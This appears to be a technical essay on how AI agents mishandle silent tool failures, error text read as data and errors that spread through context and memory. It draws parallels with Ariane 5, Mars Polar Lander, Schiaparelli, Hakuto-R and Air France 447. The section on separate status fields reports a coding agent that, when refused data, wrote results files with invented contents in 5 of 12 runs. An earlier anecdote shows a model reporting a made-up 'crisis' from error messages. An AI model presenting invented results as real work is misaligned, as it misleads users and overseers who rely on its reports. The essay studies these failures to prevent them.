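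This is good evidence that checking results helps, but the conditions are often fairly shallow. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a user asks about the weather in New York. The first tool reports 72 degrees and sunny, and the harness rejects this because the humidity is missing. A second tool reports the same weather with the humidity, and the harness accepts it. The harness would also have accepted a mistaken reading of 27 degrees from the second tool, because the condition requires only that the temperature be a number.

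More than half of the results rejected by postconditions were empty. Rejecting an empty result can keep an agent from relying on a failed search, but sometimes the result is correct because nothing matches.

### Correct answers to the wrong request

*SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading an empty result can be. Searches of a commercial database for senior staff at companies of a certain size found 28,417 people with the seniority "vp" and none with "vice_president". The database didn't use the second term, but the search returned no error.

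The count identity could easily miss this mistake. If an API takes the unknown term literally, it counts 0 people with the term and all *N* without it, so the identity still holds: 0 + *N* = *N*. The identity tests whether the API answered the request as sent, but that request may not mean what the user wanted.

The remedy is to list the accepted values in the tool's machine-readable description, where ordinary code can check them. When one parameter's description gave a single example of a department, models chose a term the database didn't accept in all 88 attempts. With the full list in the description, this happened in none of 89 attempts. Such lists are uncommon, since only 15.2% of 721,320 parameters in public API descriptions had any rule that a program could check.

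Li and colleagues also sent faulty requests to live services. All 111 requests that broke a machine-readable rule returned an error, but 44 of the 61 that broke a rule written only in prose failed without one. A checking program at Monid produced 110 of the 111 errors. The researchers are affiliated with Monid and reached the services through it. The result therefore shows that a program can enforce rules it can read, but it reveals little about how carefully the services themselves check requests.

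A list of accepted values can also mislead if it is incomplete. The description of one car-sales tool listed the options as "used or new", but the tool also accepted a code for certified pre-owned cars. When a task called for certified pre-owned cars, models searched for "used" in all 23 attempts and received a plausible list of the wrong cars. Checking relations between the results could not have revealed the error, because the tool correctly returned what the models requested.

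### Real APIs and new faults

Dip and colleagues also tested SilentGuard on nine public research APIs. They gave agents documentation with one filter name slightly wrong, and the APIs silently ignored the incorrect filter.

| Safeguard | Wrong answers | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.8% | 3.5% |
| SilentGuard | 21.3% | 69.5% |
| Check of parameter names alone | 21.0% | 70.8% |
| Check that changes the filter's value, alone | 17.8% | 25.7% |

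The simple check of parameter names did as well as the whole system. It also led to many more correct answers than withholding counts after the fact, because it turned a silent fault into an error that the agent received before the request went out, so the agent could correct the name.

Most of the remaining errors involved four APIs whose filters go inside the search text, where there is no separate parameter name to check. The count identity would have caught few of these errors. When Dip and colleagues applied it to 60 wrong answers from APIs that accept search text, it caught only eight. In 38 others, the agent had written a different but self-consistent query, for example by searching for plain words instead of a field.

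Checking names can't catch a badly formatted value either. When the documentation gave the wrong date format for one API, every answer was wrong if only names were checked. SilentGuard reduced wrong answers to 20.0%, but only 2.9% of answers were correct, and nearly all the rest were "cannot be determined".

The 1.7% figure is also a best case, because all six faults in the main test broke the count identity. After finishing the design, the researchers wrote six new kinds of fault and ran the harness on them without a model. Wrong answers fell only from 61.1% to 24.5%, and all that remained came from faults that preserved the identity. When an API was built to return wrong counts that were consistent with each other, the check caught just 2.8% of them.

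In the main test, SilentGuard also reduced correct answers from 16.4% to 2.4% of runs with a fault. Many of the lost answers probably came from runs in which the API ignored the word "not". That fault left the agent's count correct but corrupted the result of the harness's second query.

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how much a wrong answer costs. If a correct answer is worth 1 and a wrong one costs *λ*, SilentGuard does better than no safeguard when

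*λ* > (correct answers lost) / (wrong answers avoided).

This is 14.0/72.3, or about 0.2, for the original faults and 19.9/36.6, or about 0.5, for the new ones. Withholding is therefore worthwhile on both sets of faults if a wrong answer does at least about half as much harm as a correct one does good.

Dip and colleagues also had the harness recalculate a failed count in a different way. This produced correct answers in 57.3% of runs with the original faults, far more than SilentGuard did. But on the 216 tasks with new faults, the harness marked 49 wrong counts as verified, and users would have had no way to tell them from correct ones.

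## Diagnostic output read as flight data: Ariane 5 Flight 501

SilentGuard removes a number that fails a check, so the agent can't use it. Ariane 5, a European rocket, had no such protection on its first flight on 4 June 1996. Both of its navigation units detected an error and shut down, but the main computer read diagnostic output from one of them as flight data and kept steering by it. The uncrewed rocket broke up 39 seconds after the command to start its main engine.

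### From unneeded code to full nozzle deflection

Each navigation unit calculated the rocket's velocity and attitude (the direction it pointed) from measurements of rotation and acceleration. One unit was active, and the other ran alongside it as a standby with identical hardware and software. The main computer read the active unit's data and swivelled the engine nozzles to steer. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's official report, traces the trouble to code that served no purpose in flight.

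This code aligned the units before launch by working out which way was down and which way was north. It assumed the rocket was standing still, so its results were meaningless after lift-off, but it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight. On the earlier Ariane 4, keeping it running let controllers restart a countdown that had stopped in its last seconds, without repeating the alignment, which took 45 minutes or more. They used the feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 didn't need it, but the engineers kept it so that both rockets could share the software.

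One of the alignment results, the horizontal bias, depended on horizontal velocity, which Ariane 5 built up five times faster than Ariane 4. The code converted this result from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which can hold only whole numbers from −32,768 to 32,767. The result was too large, so the conversion raised an error that no code handled.

The engineers had looked for this kind of error and found seven variables that could cause it. They protected four and left the other three unprotected, both to keep the processor's load below 80% and because they believed that these values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. The board found no evidence that anyone had checked this belief against trajectory data.

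| Seconds after the engine start command | Event |
|---|---|
| −3 | The alignment code's 50-second flight period begins |
| About 7 | Lift-off |
| 36.7 | The standby unit hits the error and shuts down |
| About 36.75 | The active unit does the same |
| 39 | The rocket breaks up |
| 47 | The alignment code would have stopped |

The active unit sent a diagnostic bit pattern as it failed, and the main computer read the pattern as flight data. The computer calculated a large attitude error that didn't exist and swivelled the nozzles as far as they would go. The rocket turned until it met the air at an angle of more than 20 degrees. The aerodynamic loads tore off the boosters, which triggered the self-destruct system.

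### Three separate faults

The overflow was only one of three faults in the accident, which people often call an overflow bug. The overflow would have been harmless if the alignment code had stopped at lift-off, or if the conversion had capped the number at 32,767. The sensors in both units still worked, and the rocket didn't need the horizontal bias to fly.

The second fault was that both units ran the same software, which made the overflow a common-cause failure. The standby unit failed a twentieth of a second before it was needed. Running different software on each unit might have kept one working, though Knight and Leveson's experiment suggests this isn't certain.

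The third fault was that the main computer treated a failure report as a valid measurement, even though the inertial reference unit that sent it had detected the failure. Correcting this fault alone would not have saved the rocket. Both inertial reference units had shut down, and restarting them in flight was not feasible because the rocket's attitude would have been too difficult to recalculate.

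The board's public report doesn't explain whether the main computer failed to detect that the active unit had stopped, or detected it but had no working unit to switch to. Both are plausible. In its response, *Ariane 501* (1996), the European Space Agency promised a review of how the rocket manages double failures.

### A shutdown rule made for broken hardware

The units shut down because their specification required a unit, after any software exception, to report the failure to the main computer, store the details in memory and stop its processor. This is a good rule for random hardware failures. If a component breaks in one unit, the other is probably healthy, so it's safest to shut down the broken one and switch to the other.

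Unlike a random hardware failure, a design error is present in every copy of the software, so the rule switched off two units whose hardware was working. The board blamed a culture in the Ariane programme of "only addressing random hardware failures", in which engineers considered software correct until it was shown to be at fault. It recommended assuming that software is faulty until it is shown to be correct.

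The same confidence affected testing. The engineers had planned to include the real navigation units in simulations of the whole flight, but in 1992 they decided to use software models instead, partly because they considered the units already fully qualified. The units' specification also left out Ariane 5's trajectory, so nobody tested the units on it separately. When investigators later ran the navigation software with the actual trajectory, it failed as it had in flight.

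### Whether a failing sensor should keep sending data

The board recommended that no sensor be allowed to stop sending "best effort data". It also suggested confining exceptions to the task in which they occur. On Ariane 5, this would have ended the alignment task while the attitude calculation continued. ESA accepted the advice and said it would change the units so that a detected fault no longer shut down the processor.

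This was clearly right for Ariane 5, because the faulty value had nothing to do with the data the rocket needed, but it is less clear that it is right for every sensor. The Lion Air sensor that failed visibly was much safer than its replacement, which kept sending a wrong angle.

The choice depends on what stopping would cost. Suppose a best-effort value is good enough with probability *q*, acting on a bad value costs *L*, and stopping costs *S*. Using the value is better when

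(1 − *q*)*L* < *S*.

A rocket without attitude data is lost, so *S* is about as large as *L*, and almost any estimate is worth using unless bad steering could endanger people on the ground, which makes *L* larger. An AI agent can usually stop with much less harm. If a wrong answer does ten times as much harm as no answer, the agent should use a doubtful value only if it is more than 90% likely to be right.

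Best-effort data also makes redundancy harder. If failed units always go silent, *f* + 1 units can tolerate *f* failures, because any unit still sending is healthy. But if failed units can send wrong values, the system needs 2*f* + 1 units to outvote them. Ariane 5 had two units, so it could tolerate one failure only if the failed unit went silent. A sensor that follows the board's advice should therefore mark doubtful values so the receiver can prefer a healthy source if there is one.

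### Le Lann's objection to the board

The inquiry board attributed the loss of guidance to "specification and design errors in the software" of the navigation units. Gérard Le Lann, a computer scientist at the French research institute INRIA, disagreed. In *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), he argued that the programmers had correctly implemented an incomplete specification, and that the real faults were in system engineering, the discipline that turns the needs of the whole rocket into specifications for its parts.

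His best argument is that the size of the horizontal bias, which the software had to convert to a 16-bit integer, depends on the rocket's trajectory, and a programmer can't work that out from the code. If engineers had built the conversion as a circuit with the same limit, the flight would have failed in the same way, and calling the failure a hardware error would have been as unhelpful as calling it a software error.

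Le Lann also disagreed with the board's description of the redundancy as "considerable", calling two identical units the weakest kind imaginable. He wanted either proof that the design contained no shared fault or units that differed from each other. He also wanted the main computer to handle flight data and error messages in separate tasks. He acknowledged that this would not have saved Flight 501, but warned that handling them together could destroy a later flight.

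Le Lann's account conflicts with the board's on one detail. He writes that the horizontal bias went to the main computer and determined the nozzle commands, while the board describes it as an internal indicator of alignment precision. The board's version is more reliable, since its investigators examined the code and read the memory of both recovered units. The difference matters for the advice on best-effort data, because continuing would have been much riskier if the rocket had steered by the overflowing number.

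The board and Le Lann differ most over the remedy. The board asked for better reviews and realistic tests of the whole system, while Le Lann wanted engineers to prove the design correct before anyone built it. But the project partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the units' specification. A proof based on that specification could have missed the error, while a test with the real trajectory would have found it. Le Lann is right about where the mistake arose, but his evidence doesn't show that proofs would have worked better than the tests the board recommended.

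### Error text where an answer belongs

An agent's tools can repeat the third Ariane fault in several ways. The simplest is to put error text in the field meant for the answer. *Agent Lifecycle Toolkit (ALTK)* (2026) gives the example of a service that returns "Service under maintenance" with status 200. Agents often treat such a message as the final answer.

Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, describes a case that is remarkably close to Flight 501. Wu runs a personal assistant built on language models, and one of its nightly jobs looks for themes in about 290 notes:

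1. A malformed character in one of the sources cut off a request to a model, and the server returned an HTTP 400 error.
2. The job's logging function wrote the error to standard output, the channel that programs normally use for results.
3. The next program captured everything on that channel and saved it as the notes' content.
4. A language model looked for themes in the saved text, found error messages, and wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis". Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models, and the crisis was invented.
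5. The system sent the analysis to the user as a routine digest.

The most important repair was to send diagnostics to standard error, a separate channel meant for them. Wu documented 22 silent incidents over eight weeks, and in four of them the system presented invented content as real. Wu built the system and classified the incidents, which all come from that one system, so they show how the failure happens but not how common it is.

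A placeholder can be harder to recognise than an error message. One example in *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), a benchmark of 1,024 invented lookups, has the status "ok" but a null data field. In Wu's system, backups to an external disk failed for 60 days. The operating system was also blocking the diagnostic tools, and the assistant recorded their empty output as normal.

A default value can look normal. When Li and colleagues searched a commercial database for vice presidents, writing the range of company sizes with a hyphen instead of a comma raised the count from 28,417 to 160,884, the same count as a search with no size limit. The server had discarded the range it couldn't parse and used its default without returning an error.

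### How a separate status field helps

A receiver can use a status field to check what kind of message it has before using the content. The Model Context Protocol has two ways to report errors. If the request is malformed or names an unknown tool, the server returns an error object instead of a result, so there is no answer field to misread. If the tool runs into a problem, the server returns a result with isError set to true.

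The second kind of error puts its explanation in the same content field as an ordinary answer. In the specification's examples, this field contains a weather report in one result and "Invalid departure date" in another. Only the flag formally distinguishes the two, so a harness that drops it recreates the Ariane problem, in which diagnostic output can be read as data.

A Model Context Protocol client doesn't have to show protocol errors to the model. The accepted proposal *input validation errors as tool execution errors* therefore moved invalid inputs out of that category. The computer that received Ariane 5's diagnostic pattern could do nothing useful with it, but a language model told that a date must be in the future can choose another.

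Even without a flag, a type check would reject "Service under maintenance" where a temperature belongs. But it would accept a default of 0, so a failed tool has to leave the value out.

### Flags that are missing or ignored

Mehan (2026), in *Can MCP Clients Decide What to Do After Failure?*, caused 21 harmless failures on ten public servers, for example by calling tools that didn't exist. Typed fields, which code can read without interpreting any text, revealed 18. The other three looked like successes except in their text, which mentioned a failure. The sample is small and contains no timeouts or overloaded services, so the true share of failures that typed fields miss could be quite different.

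*A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* (Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem among 833 faults reported by developers. Some servers returned a success response when the tool had failed. Another server printed ordinary command output into the channel meant for protocol messages, which disrupted the client's message processing. This second fault is safer than the one on Ariane 5, because output that doesn't fit a strict format is hard to mistake for data.

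A flag can also be wrong, so it is useful only if its value depends on what happened. When the language model failed in one of Wu's weekly jobs, a simple text filter produced the review instead, but the job still recorded that the model had written it, because the code always set that field to true.

Even a correct flag may not affect what the model does. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, surveyed the software that runs language models and found no engine that annotates failed tool results before the model reads them. They then tested whether the place where an error appears changes the model's response. After a temporary error in the ordinary tool message, five of six models repeated the call in at most 37% of cases. When the researchers replaced the failed exchange with a note from the software that ran the tool, the same five models nearly always took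 the right action.

Deleting the failed exchange also made Llama models much less likely to stop after errors they could not fix. Llama-3.3-70B correctly stopped after 95% of these errors when the exchange was kept, but after only 2% when it was deleted. Keeping the exchange and adding the note in a new user message raised the rate to 100%.

Woo and colleagues also gave a coding agent tasks that needed data from a service that refused it access. Without the note, the agent still wrote a results file in 5 of 12 runs, with contents it must have invented. With the note, it reported the problem in all 12 runs and never wrote a file. The difference is large, though the test was small and used two models.

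The software had to guess the kind of failure from the error's wording, and its notes gave the right advice for only 29.8% of explicit errors on one benchmark. When the harness had exact information about which fault had occurred, agents' completion rate on tasks with errors was 17 to 19 percentage points higher. Tools could supply this information, but Mehan found that the protocol has no standard field in a failed tool's result for the cause or for whether retrying is safe.

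## False touchdown, saturation and a rejected true reading: three failed landings

Ariane 5's main computer steered by a bad value as soon as it arrived. Software can also store a bad value and act on it later, which is probably how Mars Polar Lander was lost in 1999, or use it to calculate other values, as happened on Schiaparelli, a European Mars lander, in 2016. A third lander, Hakuto-R, crashed on the Moon in 2023 after its software rejected a correct reading.

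### Mars Polar Lander: a false touchdown stored for a minute

NASA's Mars Polar Lander reached Mars on 3 December 1999, and controllers never heard from it again. Each of its three legs had a magnetic sensor that signalled when the foot touched the ground. The engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown, because their thrust could otherwise tip the lander over. So the software was designed to stop them as soon as any one leg signalled touchdown on two consecutive readings, 10 milliseconds apart.

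The legs unfolded at an altitude of about 1,500 metres, while the lander was still hanging from its parachute. The jolt could make a sensor briefly signal touchdown. *Mars Polar Lander/Deep Space 2 Loss*, the technical findings of JPL, the NASA laboratory that managed the mission, gives the typical length of these false signals as 5 to 33 milliseconds. A signal of 20 milliseconds or more always covers two readings, and one shorter than 10 never does. Whether a signal between those lengths covers two depends on when it starts, and a 16-millisecond signal has a 60% chance of doing so.

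After two positive readings in a row, the software stored a touchdown for that leg and kept it stored when the sensor returned to normal. About a minute later, when the radar detected an altitude of 40 metres, the software began to act on the stored values. In simplified form, the logic was:

```
every 10 ms, for each leg:
    last[leg] = current[leg]
    current[leg] = read_sensor(leg)
    if last[leg] and current[leg]:
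        touchdown[leg] = true
    if enabled and healthy[leg] and touchdown[leg]:
        stop_engines()

once, at 40 m:
    for each leg:
        if last[leg] and current[leg]:
            healthy[leg] = false
    enabled = true
```

The check at 40 metres excluded any sensor that was signalling touchdown at that moment. Engineers had tested it with a sensor stuck on, and it worked. But a working sensor that had misfired for a fraction of a second before the check would pass as healthy, and the software would keep the false touchdown stored as true.

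Engineers corrected the code for the next lander, planned for 2001, by adding one line:

```
every 10 ms, for each leg:
    last[leg] = current[leg]
    current[leg] = read_sensor(leg)
    touchdown[leg] = false              # the missing line
    if last[leg] and current[leg]:
        touchdown[leg] = true
    if enabled and healthy[leg] and touchdown[leg]:
        stop_engines()
```

The table follows one leg whose sensor gives a false signal for 25 milliseconds.

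| Moment | Sensor | Stored touchdown, original code | Stored touchdown, corrected code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the legs unfold | Off | False | False |
| During the false signal | On | True | True |
| Just after it ends | Off | True | False |
| At 40 metres | Off | True, so the engines stop | False, so the engines keep running |
| On the ground | On | Too late | True, so the engines stop |

Requiring more consecutive readings would have been a poor fix because it delays engine shutdown, while clearing the stored value adds no delay. A 33-millisecond signal can cover four readings, so the software would have needed five. After a real touchdown, the fifth positive reading arrives 40 to 50 milliseconds later, which uses up nearly all the time allowed for stopping the engines.

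At 40 metres the lander should have been descending at about 13 metres per second. If the engines stopped at that height, it would have hit the ground at about 22 metres per second (50 miles per hour), fast enough to destroy it.

No flight data confirm this account, because the lander was not designed to send any during the descent. The best evidence is a test in which engineers unfolded the legs of the 2001 lander twice at Martian temperatures. Each time, at least one sensor gave a false signal of 25 milliseconds or longer, which would have stopped the engines. JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) concludes that there is "little doubt" about the probable cause, but that other causes can't be ruled out without data. The tests strongly suggest that the software would have failed at 40 metres, but they can't show that the lander got that far.

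### How the error survived testing

The system requirements prohibited the software from using the touchdown sensors until the lander was 12 metres above the surface, a height that engineers later changed to 40 metres. This rule would have prevented the problem, but the software specification omitted it, so the programmers may not have known about it and nobody tested it. The specification did include a requirement to start reading the sensors early to keep the processor's load constant.

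In June 1998, engineers unfolded the legs with the flight software running. A mistake in the wiring diagram had disconnected the sensors from the software, so the test could not reveal the problem. They corrected the wiring and checked it by pushing up on the feet, but did not unfold the legs again.

Before the landing, a team of more than 50 specialists listed a premature touchdown signal among the ways the mission could fail. Lockheed Martin, which built the lander, described the software to them, and they were satisfied that it was safe. An engineer found the error by accident, only after the loss, during a test of the 2001 lander. The engineer pressed a button that simulated touchdown too early and then released it, but the engines still shut down prematurely.

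### Schiaparelli: from a saturated sensor to a negative altitude

Schiaparelli reached Mars on 19 October 2016 to test landing technology for a later mission. Its inertial unit measured how fast it was rotating, and the software added up these rates to calculate its attitude. Tolker-Nielsen (2017), in *EXOMARS 2016*, the public version of the European Space Agency's inquiry report, describes what went wrong:

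1. The parachute opened at about twice the speed of sound, and the lander swung faster than the inertial unit could measure. The unit raised a flag to report that it was saturated.
2. For as long as the flag was set, the software assumed that the lander was rotating steadily at the highest measurable rate. The calculated attitude ended up wrong by about 165 degrees, as if the lander were almost upside down.
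3. The radar then measured the distance to the ground correctly, but the software used the wrong attitude to convert this distance into an altitude. The result was negative.
4. A consistency check between the radar and the inertial data failed for more than five seconds. The software then used the radar anyway.
5. Because the calculated altitude was below the limit for releasing the parachute, the software released it.
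6. The thrusters started, but the software switched them off after 3 seconds instead of about 30.
7. The lander fell from about 3.7 kilometres and hit the ground at roughly 150 metres per second.

The conversion in the third step is simple trigonometry. If the radar measures a distance *d* along the lander's axis, and that axis is tilted from the vertical by an angle *θ*, the altitude is

*h* = *d* cos *θ*.

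With *θ* = 165°, the cosine is −0.97, so a distance of 3.7 kilometres becomes an altitude of −3.6 kilometres. An attitude error of 10 degrees would have given 3.64 kilometres, only 1.5% too low. A small attitude error therefore barely changes the calculated altitude, but a large one can produce an impossible value.

The negative altitude also explains the short burn. The software stopped the thrusters when the lander's energy, based on its height and vertical speed, fell below a threshold. Per kilogram, this energy is roughly

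*gh* + *v*²/2.

Gravity on Mars is about 3.7 m/s², so an altitude of −3,600 metres contributes about −13,000 joules per kilogram. A speed of 100 metres per second adds only 5,000. The total was far below the threshold from the start, and the software switched off the thrusters as soon as its other rules allowed.

### Saturation and the missing checks

The inertial unit flagged the original fault, but the software used the flag incorrectly. A saturated reading shows that the true rate is at least as high as the limit, but the software treated the limit as the exact rate. It also kept doing so for too long. The lander was swinging back and forth about 2.5 times a second, so its real rotation changed direction every fifth of a second and largely cancelled out, while the constant rate in the software kept adding up in one direction.

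The engineers believed the flag would stay set for only 15 milliseconds, but nobody had measured this when the unit was delivered. At 150 degrees per second, for example, the error grows by about 2 degrees in 15 milliseconds and takes more than a second to grow by 165 degrees. The inquiry concluded that the landing would probably have succeeded if the flag had stayed set for only 15 milliseconds, and that the design's other weaknesses would then probably have gone unnoticed.

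The inquiry also blamed simulations that underestimated how violently a parachute can shake a lander at supersonic speed. Better simulations or a shorter flag would have prevented this crash, but checks on the calculated values would have been more broadly useful, because they could detect an attitude error from any source. Tolker-Nielsen recommends several plausibility checks, including these:

- A lander above the ground can't have a negative altitude.
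- Its altitude can't change from 3.7 kilometres to below zero within a second.
- Its downward acceleration can't exceed gravity.

The radar echoes were also evidence. If the lander had been almost upside down, its radar would have pointed at the sky and could not have received an echo from the ground.

The consistency check detected the problem, but its designers had assumed that any disagreement would come from the radar. They reasoned that the lander couldn't land without radar, so after five seconds the software should use it regardless. That reasoning was sound but incomplete. The radar was correct, and the software should have questioned the attitude instead. The inquiry believed the lander could have used the radar to recalculate its attitude relative to the vertical, and might still have landed softly.

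### Hakuto-R: a correct altitude rejected

The Japanese company ispace tried to land Hakuto-R on the Moon on 26 April 2023. According to ispace (2023), the lander flew over the rim of a crater, a cliff about 3 kilometres high, and the measured altitude rose sharply as the ground dropped away. The gap between this measurement and the software's own estimate was larger than the designers had expected, so the software classified the reading as a sensor fault and stopped using the measured altitude. The news report *Private Japanese moon lander crashed after being confused by a crater* says the software relied instead on a calculation of where the lander should be at that point in the mission.

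The rest of the descent went almost exactly as planned, but at the wrong height. The lander slowed to less than 1 metre per second, and its estimated altitude reached zero while it was still about 5 kilometres up. It kept descending slowly until it ran out of fuel, then fell. In the Moon's gravity, an object that falls from 5 kilometres hits the surface at about 127 metres per second.

The filter was meant to keep the lander stable if the altitude sensor failed, so it rejected any reading too far from the software's estimate. Once such a filter rejects a correct reading, it can go on rejecting correct readings indefinitely. Suppose the filter allows a gap of 1 kilometre, the estimate is 10 and the sensor correctly reads 13. After the lander descends 2 kilometres, the estimate is 8 and the reading is 11. The gap is still 3, so the filter rejects the new reading too. Moon Monday, a newsletter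 on lunar exploration, presumes that this happened on Hakuto-R. The final error of 5 kilometres was larger than the cliff's height, so the estimate probably contained another error that the rejected readings could also have corrected.

The software could have accepted the new altitude after a series of readings that fell at the expected rate. This rule would still have rejected readings from a sensor that was stuck or producing random spikes, but it would have accepted them from a sensor with a constant error. It would have been better to include the cliff in the expected altitude, since ispace had terrain data for the Moon and knew the route.

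The simulations didn't expose the problem because ispace changed the landing site after the critical design review in February 2021. Moon Monday reports that the original site was on a plain and that ispace chose the new one, inside a crater, a month before launch. ispace acknowledges that its simulations didn't adequately represent the terrain along the new route.

Schiaparelli's software overrode a check that had correctly found a disagreement, while Hakuto-R's software acted on a false alarm from its check. A stricter or looser rule about acting on such checks would therefore have helped one lander at most. Both landers' designers had assumed that the sensor would be wrong and the estimate right.

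### Early errors in an agent's context

A wrong tool result stays in an agent's context, the text it has gathered so far, much as the false touchdown signal stayed in Mars Polar Lander's software. Later steps can build on it, as Schiaparelli's software built on a wrong attitude estimate. *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long data analyses, uses the term "cascade error" for a step that is reasonable in itself but wrong because it uses an earlier wrong result.

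*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) tests how much one early error matters. Seven fairly old models performed tasks with simulated tools, such as a calendar and a weather service. In half of the runs, the experimenter changed one argument in the first tool call to a wrong but valid value. For example, an agent that asked for the weather in London might receive the weather in Manchester.

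Across 1,085 pairs of runs, the share of wrong final answers rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. In the 376 pairs where the run with the changed argument made no invalid tool calls and did use its tools, it rose from 26.3% to 71.0%. The second comparison is less rigorous because Gurram selected those pairs by what happened after the change. But it better reflects the effect of a wrong value that reaches the agent, since many of the other runs never executed a tool call.

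Agents rarely recovered. In 157 of the 286 tasks that went from right to wrong, the agent never repeated the call with the correct argument. In 152 of those, its original request was correct, so it could have caught the error by comparing the result with that request.

This effect is hard to measure. When a panel of three language models judged the same pairs of answers, the measured increase was only 2.5 points, mainly because the panel compared the answers with task descriptions instead of the true values. Gurram also withdrew an earlier estimate that errors propagate with a probability of about 0.62. Many of the runs behind that estimate had never used the wrong value.

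### How errors spread through long tasks

The effect of an early error depends on how much later work uses it. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) had a model calculate a checksum through a long sequence of tool calls, each of which depended on earlier results. Every failed run began with a single error that corrupted the rest. Most of these errors came from carrying values forward incorrectly, and few came from arithmetic. Voting among repeated calculations could remove the arithmetic mistakes but not the errors in carrying values forward.

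*Dude, Where's My State?* (2026) breaks down the errors in one 64-step run. The agent made 19 errors because it lacked a value it needed from an earlier step, and 26 more because it built on earlier wrong answers. It made no independent calculation errors. In a running-sum task, missing values alone would have left 36% of the answers correct, but errors carried forward from earlier steps reduced this to 16.1%.

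Models are also more likely to make mistakes when their context contains their own earlier ones, according to *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025). Asking them to check their work did not fully solve this. Showing them only the most recent steps helped considerably, but this suits only tasks that don't need older information. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) found that the effect did not depend on the model's size, but disappeared when models reasoned at length before answering.

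The corrected Mars Polar Lander code acts only on current readings, which suggests another defence. A harness could repeat an important lookup just before an agent does something irreversible. Repeating the lookup would help only if the fault was temporary, and it would not correct other values the agent had already calculated from the first result.

### Correcting a stored error

Some agents also save notes in a memory that lasts beyond a single conversation. In *When Errors Become Memories*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) inserted a false statement into the third turn of conversations with two small models and followed it for 12 more turns. They counted only conversations in which the statement had entered the memory.

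The error raised the share of ordinary answers containing it by 58 to 64 percentage points in the next turn, but by only 4 to 7 points in the twelfth. It lasted longer in the memory, and direct questions could still bring it out after it had disappeared from ordinary answers. A few good answers are therefore weak evidence that an agent has recovered, just as a normal sensor reading at 40 metres was weak evidence that Mars Polar Lander's stored values were correct.

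The researchers then tried to repair the damage in one of the models. Restoring the correct memory removed 70.2% of the remaining effect, and restoring the conversation removed 27.5%. Doing both removed 98.3%.

A repair can make things worse if it changes only the agent's record of what happened. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) used tasks in which an agent fills in a plan, such as a week's meals, by looking up values and saving them. They had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 continue 319 unfinished runs in which an agent had saved a wrong value, then measured how many of the next few entries that still needed work ended up correct.

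| What the researchers changed in the record | Correct entries | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Added a note that named the mistake and gave the correct value | 66% | 51% with a note that contained no useful information |
| Rewrote the agent's earlier action as if it had saved the correct value | 44% | 50% with the original record |

Both edits gave the model the correct value, but the second also implied that nothing was left to fix. That implication may be why the second edit did harm, though the edits also differed in where the value appeared and who seemed to have written it.

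A second experiment, in simulated everyday apps, more cleanly separated what the agent was told from what had happened. When a change to the database had not taken effect, agents completed 28% of tasks after a message that falsely reported success, compared with 45% after one that correctly reported failure. When the change had taken effect, the success message raised completion from 38% to 49%. A harness that summarises or tidies an agent's history should therefore correct the saved data first, or leave the error visible with a note beside it.

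## What happens after a reading is rejected: Air France 447

Unlike Hakuto-R, which crashed after its software rejected a correct reading, Air France flight 447 crashed after its computers correctly rejected wrong ones. The Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009 when ice blocked its airspeed probes. The autopilot switched off within about two seconds, contrary to a common account that it kept using the false speeds. The pilots then lost control of the aircraft, although its engines and control surfaces still worked. It hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes later, killing all 228 people on board.

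### From ice crystals to a stall

The aircraft was cruising at 35,000 feet at night among tropical storm clouds. Its Pitot probes had heaters, but too many ice crystals in the air can overwhelm them. The crystals then build up inside the tube, and the measured airspeed drops. According to the BEA, such blockages usually clear by themselves within a minute or two.

Two of the three airspeed readings dropped almost together, so the voting rule could not preserve the correct one. The flight controls switched to alternate 2 law, which removed the aircraft's automatic protection against stalling.

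| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | The autopilot disconnects and the flight controls change mode |
| 2:10:08 | The third speed has dropped too. The automatic thrust control and the steering guidance are lost |
| 2:10:16 | The pilots notice that they have lost the speeds. The nose is rising towards 11 degrees |
| 2:10:36 | The left-hand speed display is correct again, after 29 seconds |
| 2:10:51 | The stall warning starts and sounds for 54 seconds |
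| About 2:11:06 | All three displayed speeds agree again |
| 2:11:42 | The captain returns from a rest break. The aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet per minute |
| 2:14:28 | The recordings end |

The copilot in the right-hand seat was flying. When the autopilot disconnected, the aircraft rolled to the right, and he corrected with large sideways stick movements. In the new mode the stick moved the roll controls directly, so the aircraft handled differently from usual. He also pulled the stick back, and the climb rate reached about 7,000 feet per minute. An aircraft can climb that fast at high altitude only by losing speed. As Flight 447 slowed, its angle of attack increased until the wings stalled.

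The BEA simulated the first 50 seconds without the pilot's inputs. The simulated aircraft rolled gradually to the left, but its pitch and altitude changed little, so the climb was mainly due to his inputs and not to the turbulence.

The reason he kept pulling back is much less certain. The false pressure had also made his altitude reading drop by about 330 feet, so he may have been trying to regain height. He may also have feared flying too fast, because the cockpit's message screen showed a maximum speed but no minimum. BEA thinks surprise fairly easily explains his abrupt first reaction, but not his continued nose-up inputs.

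### Steering guidance that came and went

A flight director shows a pair of bars on the pilot's main display, indicating which way to steer. On the A330, the bars disappear when the computers reject two of the three air-data sources, but the flight director stays switched on. If two sources agree again for about a second, the bars reappear automatically.

On flight 447, the flight director bars reappeared four times within 42 seconds of the autopilot disconnection. From the second time onwards, their target was a vertical speed instead of the cruising altitude. At 2:10:26 the target was a climb of 6,000 feet per minute, about as fast as the aircraft was already climbing by mistake. From 2:10:47 it was 1,400 feet per minute, and the bars stayed on display for most of the long stall warning. BEA thinks the copilot probably tried to follow them without noticing that the target had changed.

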